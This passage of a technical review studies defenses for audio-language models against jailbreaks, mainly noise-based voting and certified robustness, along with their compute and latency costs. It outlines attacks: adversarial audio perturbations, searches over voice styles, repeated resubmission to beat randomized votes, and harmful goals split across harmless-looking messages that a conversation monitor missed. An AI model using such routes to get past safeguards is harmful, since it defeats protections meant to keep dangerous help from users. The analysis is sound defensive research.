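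Both attacks had at most 100 rounds to find a working perturbation. By round 50, about 60 percent of attempts had succeeded against the defense and about 80 percent without it. Peri and colleagues note that an attacker with more computing power could do better, so 68.2 percent is not an upper limit. That figure also can't be used in the voting formula, because the paper doesn't report how often each successful recording worked on fresh noise.

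They present the louder perturbation as a partial success for the defense, since people can hear it. That helps against an attacker who hides a command in a video and has to avoid alarming the person watching, but not against someone who wants bomb-making instructions from their own phone, since they don't need to hide the attack from anyone.

Different limits on loudness may also explain part of the gap between the two adaptive tests. Peri and colleagues set no limit on how loud the attack could be. Shamsaie and Modarressi required the speech to mask the attack, and far fewer of their jailbreaks got past the noise, even though they allowed ten times as many rounds. The tests also used different models and attacks, which probably contributed to the gap.

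### Trying again

Fresh noise gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. If a vote fails with probability f each time, independently, the chance that it fails at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A vote that fails 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the vote could fail only about once in 2,000 tries.

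Using more copies can protect against repeated tries for some attacks. If an attack succeeds on 30 percent of noisy copies, it wins a vote over 101 copies less than 0.01 percent of the time, so the chance that any of 100 tries succeeds is below 1 percent. But if the attack succeeds on 60 percent of copies, adding copies makes it more likely to succeed on the first try.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is again 1 percent, but repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. Real attempts probably lie between these extremes. If each of the 20 voice styles in the test by Feng and colleagues had an independent 7.1 percent chance, the search would have succeeded 77 percent of the time. The measured rate was 45.8 percent, which suggests that successes cluster on particular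 requests and models, although the voices may also have differed in strength.

### Limits on tries and memory of refusals

The simplest defense is to limit how many times a person can try. At a 1 percent failure rate, an attacker has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, compared with 63 percent in 100 tries. Peri and colleagues mention that providers may limit queries this way, which would hinder attackers who have to learn about a model by querying it.

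A limit on attempts does less against an attacker who has a copy of the model, because they can search in private and play only the finished recording. If the provider keeps the model secret, the attacker can prepare the recording on a different one. Among the models that Peri and colleagues trained, perturbations transferred this way succeeded between 0 and 19.5 percent of the time when no defense was used. An attacker with several accounts can also spread the attempts across them.

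The assistant could store its decision for each recording and repeat it if the same recording returns, so that an attacker can't get a different decision by resubmitting it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that an attacker can overcome a different randomized defense, with about five times as many queries, by resubmitting the same input until two different outputs appear. Storing decisions only works for exact digital copies, since two playbacks in a room never produce identical recordings.

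A better memory would recognize a refused request in any voice or language. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a perfect one would have stopped the search after the first refusal and reduced its success from 45.8 percent to 7.1 percent, the rate for the ordinary voice. However, the undefended models already refused 17.1 percent of harmless requests, and with such a memory, a person who rephrased one of those would be refused again.

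Remembering earlier refusals also fails when no message triggers a refusal. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested attacks that spread a harmful goal over four harmless-looking messages. They succeeded 42.1 percent of the time on average, including on the four models that had refused all the single-message attacks. A monitor that checked the whole conversation after each message raised no alarm in 87.9 percent of the successful attacks. Its stopping rule was chosen for the audit, so another rule might do better. A vote on each message separately would use even less information than the monitor did.

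### Combining the vote with other safeguards

Since the vote mainly addresses computed sounds, it makes sense to pair it with a defense that addresses the meaning of a request. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, the input filter more than halved the success rate of narrative framing but hardly affected the search over voices. The defensive instruction reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 10 percent, but it also made the model refuse nearly half of all harmless requests.

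Two safeguards that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss 4 percent if their errors were independent. If both missed the same attacks, the second would add nothing. For this reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats a stack of defenses as an ensemble, and tests it against an attacker who knows the defense. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found no defense that was best against every attack, and that nobody had systematically tested combinations.

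A safeguard inside the model could make the vote more effective. Suppose a story succeeds on 60 percent of noisy copies, so an eleven-copy vote fails 75 percent of the time. If a defensive instruction lowered the success rate on each copy to 40 percent, the vote would fail only 25 percent of the time, so a 20-point improvement per copy would become a 50-point improvement in the vote. But the vote would also amplify refusals of harmless requests by the same amount if the instruction raised their refusal rate on each copy from 40 to 60 percent.

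Steering the model's internal activations toward refusal is another possible defense. *SARSteer* reports that this reduced the success rate of reworded requests converted to speech from 58 to 10 percent on the Kimi-Audio model, and that of computed perturbations from 24.4 to 6.0 percent on Qwen2-Audio. The Kimi-Audio test used only 50 requests per attack, and neither result includes a vote. If steering already stops most attacks of both kinds on a single run, running extra copies for a vote is justified only if it stops enough of the few attacks that remain.

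## What do the extra samples cost?

A vote over ten copies takes about ten times the computation of a single answer. If the copies run in parallel, all ten answers may be complete in little more time than one would take. The user still waits longer to hear a reply, because an ordinary assistant starts speaking well before its answer is complete. Certification needs hundreds or thousands of copies.

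### Counting the work

N noisy copies need N passes through the audio encoder and N generated answers. Voting on harm also takes at most N judge calls. Grouping the answers by meaning takes N − 1 comparisons if they all agree. If no two agree, it takes N(N − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten copies and 499,500 for 1,000. Real answers rarely differ that much. If they have only three meanings, each new answer needs at most three comparisons, so 1,000 answers take fewer than 3,000.

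Grouping can also add delay, because the procedure of Seferis and colleagues places the answers one at a time. If a comparison took 0.7 seconds, nine in a row would add more than six seconds. Running all 45 comparisons at once would avoid the wait, but most of them would be unnecessary whenever the answers agree. SmoothGuard's clustering takes less compute because its small embedding model processes each answer once and generates no text.

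The copies can share only the computation that comes before the audio. A language model's intermediate results at each position depend only on that position and the earlier ones, so if a fixed text instruction comes first, the system can process it once and reuse the results for every copy. It must process the noisy audio and any text after it separately for each copy. Sharing the instruction saves little computation, because the defensive instruction that Feng and colleagues tested has only 60 words, while ten ordinary answers can total thousands of tokens.

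### Ten copies in seconds

Feng and colleagues also timed their ten open audio-language models. On plain harmful requests, a model took 2.33 seconds on average to answer, and the judge took another 0.70 seconds. Ten copies would therefore take about 30 seconds in sequence or about 3 seconds in parallel. Either way, they need ten model runs and ten judge calls, and running them in parallel requires enough hardware to do them all at once.

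Most of those answers were refusals, which are short. On the 23 requests that all ten models answered, the average answer had 276 tokens and took the model 5.35 seconds and the judge 0.99 seconds. Ten copies of such a request would take 63 seconds in sequence or 6.3 in parallel. These figures are a better guide to everyday use, where most requests are harmless.

The parallel figures are optimistic. Feng and colleagues ran one request at a time, so their timings don't show how much ten simultaneous copies would slow each other down. A full vote also has to wait for the slowest copy. The timings for short refusals and longer answers suggest that a run takes about 0.9 seconds plus 0.016 seconds per token. At the models' 1,024-token limit, one copy could take about 17 seconds while the others finished in five seconds.

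Attackers can also increase the provider's computing load. Without a defense, the search over 20 voice styles used about 31 seconds of model and judge time per request. With a ten-copy vote, the same search would take more than five minutes of the provider's computing time. Limiting the number of tries reduces this load as well as the risk.

### Why the reply has to wait

An ordinary assistant can start speaking as soon as the model has written a few words, and the model writes the rest while the person listens. An assistant that votes on complete answers can't do this, because the answer isn't chosen until the vote ends and the assistant can't take back words the person has already heard. At the speeds above, the person would wait more than six seconds for an ordinary answer.

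That is a long pause in conversation. Shamsaie and Modarressi say that live speech models reply in less than a second. Such a model also listens and speaks continuously, so it has no natural point to hold a vote.

Voting on only the opening words would shorten the wait. Hase and colleagues' method for text, RESTA, votes on the first 20 tokens and then finishes the answer in a single run. Ten complete answers of 276 tokens would total 2,760 tokens, while ten 20-token openings and one continuation would total 456. Generating an opening would take about 1.2 seconds, so with a judge call the assistant could start speaking after about two seconds. It would still have to encode all ten noisy recordings.

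The opening of an answer may not show what follows. "That depends on the bank" could begin an answer about business hours or a robbery plan. An attacker who knows about the vote could also try to make the assistant apologize first and then give the instructions.

The assistant could reduce this risk by speaking the opening while the other copies finish their answers and the judge checks them. Twenty tokens are roughly 15 words, which take about six seconds to say. If the full vote confirmed the choice, the assistant would keep speaking, and if not, it would stop and refuse. This would hide most of the delay but save no computation, since every copy would still write a complete answer. It would also work only if the model writes much faster than the assistant speaks.

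### Stopping when the outcome is settled

A majority vote over eleven copies is decided once six verdicts agree. The system can then cancel any copies still running without weakening the defense, because they can't change the result. If the copies run in parallel, the system also doesn't have to wait for one very slow answer. However, the user may hear a shorter reply, because short answers finish first.

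Running the copies one at a time would save the most computation but cause the longest wait. A developer could instead run six at once and the other five only if the first six disagree. Starting with two copies uses less computation. If their verdicts match, the system returns one of their answers. If they differ, it runs nine more and takes a majority of all eleven.

The table compares these rules for a harmless request that the model refuses on 10 percent of copies and an attack that succeeds on 30 percent. It assumes that the copies are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

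| Rule | Average runs, harmless request | Average runs, attack | Attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| All eleven copies | 11 | 11 | 8% |
| One at a time until six agree | 6.7 | 8.3 | 8% |
| Six, then five more if they disagree | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8% |
| Two, then nine more if they disagree | 3.6 | 5.8 | 13% |

Starting with two copies saves about two thirds of the work on the harmless request and still stops more than half of the attacks that would beat a single noisy copy. This approach is less safe than the full vote because two harmful answers in a row end the vote early.

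Stopping early saves fewer samples when the threshold is stricter. If three refusals in eleven are enough to refuse a request, a harmless request needs at least nine answers that aren't refusals before the outcome is certain. If one refusal is enough, it needs all eleven, and that rule also causes the most wrongful refusals.

### Voting only on suspicious requests

An assistant could also save computing time by checking every recording with a fast filter and running the full vote only on those it flags. Feng and colleagues tested one such filter, VoiceShield, which takes 0.136 seconds, about 2 percent of the time needed to answer an ordinary request and judge the answer. They used it to block requests, but it could also trigger a vote.

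This filter raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered by about 14 percentage points, so it must have flagged at least that share of them. If each flagged request got ten copies and every other request got one, the average would be at least 2.2 runs per request. Everyday requests would probably trigger fewer votes, because the harmless requests in this test included sensitive topics. A false alarm would also do less harm than it does when the filter blocks requests, because it would only start a vote.

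The weakness is that an attack the filter misses never goes to a vote. VoiceShield blocked only 46 percent of the requests that all ten models refused. If it also missed the other 54 percent when they carried a perturbation, those requests would get only a single run. A developer could add noise to that run with almost no extra computation, though noise can make ordinary answers less useful. The filter also responds mainly to harmful speech, so it might miss a perturbation hidden in a harmless question.

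### Merging many transcripts

Voting on transcripts avoids writing ten answers, but merging the transcripts also takes time. Olivier and Raj found that ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, while the time for counting or averaging grows in proportion to it. They consider more than 50 transcripts impractical, and the public version of ROVER does not merge that many by default.

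Merging 16 transcripts took negligible time, and the recognizer could usually process all 16 copies in one batch. Using 32 transcripts did not improve accuracy in the tests, so the limit on batch size hardly matters in practice.

The extra computation matters more for proofs of robustness. Olivier and Raj show that if most noisy transcripts stay within a chosen error rate of a given sentence, most will still do so after a small enough perturbation to the audio. Checking this condition doesn't require merging the transcripts, but it takes thousands of recognizer runs, and Olivier and Raj call checking it on large recognizers an open problem.

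### How many copies a certificate needs

The certified radius depends on how precisely the system can estimate the winning share of the vote, and as the earlier table of copies and radii shows, this takes many samples. Seferis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the cost of using n copies:

radius with n copies / radius with unlimited copies ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z / √n

Here z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 at 99.9 percent confidence. Because the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, halving it takes four times as many copies.

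The formula gives 1 − 0.54, or 46 percent of the ideal radius, at n = 100 and 95 percent at n = 10,000. The certified radius with 100 copies should therefore be about 49 percent of the radius with 10,000, which agrees with the half that Seferis and colleagues measured.

For a single request, the formula is rough when there are few copies. When 90 of 100 copies agree, an exact calculation gives a certified radius of 0.76σ, which is 59 percent of the 1.28σ that a 90 percent share gives with unlimited copies. The formula gives 46 percent. When 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the exact figure is 96 percent and the formula gives 95 percent.

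The factor 1.64 is an average. Seferis and colleagues derive it from an expression that they describe as almost constant for winning shares above 70 percent, but the expression gives about 2.5 at a share of 70 percent, 1.3 at 95 percent and 2.8 at 99.9 percent. The formula therefore describes a typical set of requests better than it describes any single request.

At n = 10, the formula fails because it gives a negative radius, 1 − 1.71 = −0.71 times the ideal, and the result stays negative up to n = 29. Ten unanimous copies actually certify a radius of 0.003σ, and 29 certify 0.80σ. The formula assumes that the vote count follows a bell curve and that the uncertainty is small enough for its effect on the radius to be roughly linear. Neither assumption holds for so few votes.

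Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) reported in an earlier paper on image classifiers, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20 percent. The reduction depends on how many copies you start with. By the newer formula, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by 16 percent, but going from 10,000 to 100 reduces it by 51 percent.

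### Certification times on four processors

Seferis and colleagues timed their certification of a vision-language model on four A100 data-center processors with 40 GB of memory each. The time in the last row of the table is their time for 1,000 copies, scaled in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Share of ideal radius by the formula | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −71% (meaningless) | about 1.6 s |
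| 50 | 24% | about 1.6 s |
| 100 | 46% | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 83% | about 38 s |
| 10,000 | 95% | more than 6 minutes |

Processing up to about 50 copies takes hardly any longer than processing one. A processor has to read the model's billions of parameters from memory to write each token, and one reading can serve every copy in a batch. Once the batch is large enough to keep the processors fully busy, extra copies take extra time. Seferis and colleagues expect that doubling the number of processors would halve the times. That is plausible for 1,000 copies, but no number of processors would bring the total below the time of a single run.

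On these machines, a working vote over ten copies would add almost no delay. But Seferis and colleagues caution that production servers may not have spare capacity, because they already fill their batches with requests from different users. A server that can produce 50 answers at once could serve 50 people without voting, but only five if each request needs ten copies. At busy times, the other 45 would have to wait or the provider would have to buy more processors.

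Thirty-eight seconds is too long to certify every spoken request while the person waits. A developer could instead certify a set of test recordings before release to see how often the system reaches a required radius. At the measured speed, a thousand recordings with 1,000 copies each would take about 11 hours. The results would help the developer choose a model or a noise level, but each certificate would cover only its own test recording.

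### Certifying with fewer copies

Many requests need far fewer than 10,000 copies, because the developer only wants to know whether the radius reaches a chosen target. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) tests this in stages. The program evaluates a small batch of noisy copies and certifies the target radius if the votes are clear enough. It stops if an upper confidence bound suggests that certification won't succeed. Otherwise, it repeats the test with a much larger, fresh batch.

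The program can't repeat the ordinary test after every copy and stop at the first success, because each extra test adds another chance of passing by luck. It can instead test at a few planned stages and divide the permitted error among them. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the program can check after each copy. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an input reaches a target radius.

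| Target radius | Staged testing | Best confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

The savings range from 40 to 73 percent, but 531 runs would still take about 20 seconds on the four processors Seferis and colleagues used, judging from their times for 100 and 1,000 copies.

Sampling can stop much sooner on prompts where the model gives mostly harmful answers. Seferis and colleagues say that a handful of samples was enough to predict the failure on prompt 7, which was one of these. Their formula doesn't support this conclusion for fewer than 30 copies, but a direct calculation does. If the first ten verdicts are all harmful, the underlying share of harmless verdicts is below one half at 99.9 percent confidence.

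### Paying during training instead

The agent that Shamsaie and Modarressi trained with noise for deployment needs no extra computation per request. Its training takes about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.4 times for training on computed attacks.

Training the agent took about five days on 32 H100 processors, or 3,840 processor-hours. The noise accounts for roughly 1,100 of those hours if the total includes it, and would add about 1,500 if it doesn't. With nine extra runs of 5.35 seconds each per request, the vote would use as much processor time as the noise after roughly 100,000 ordinary requests. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two sets of timings come from different processors and running the copies in batches would raise the number considerably. A busy voice service would still pass it quickly, but a developer who can't retrain the model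 can only use the vote.
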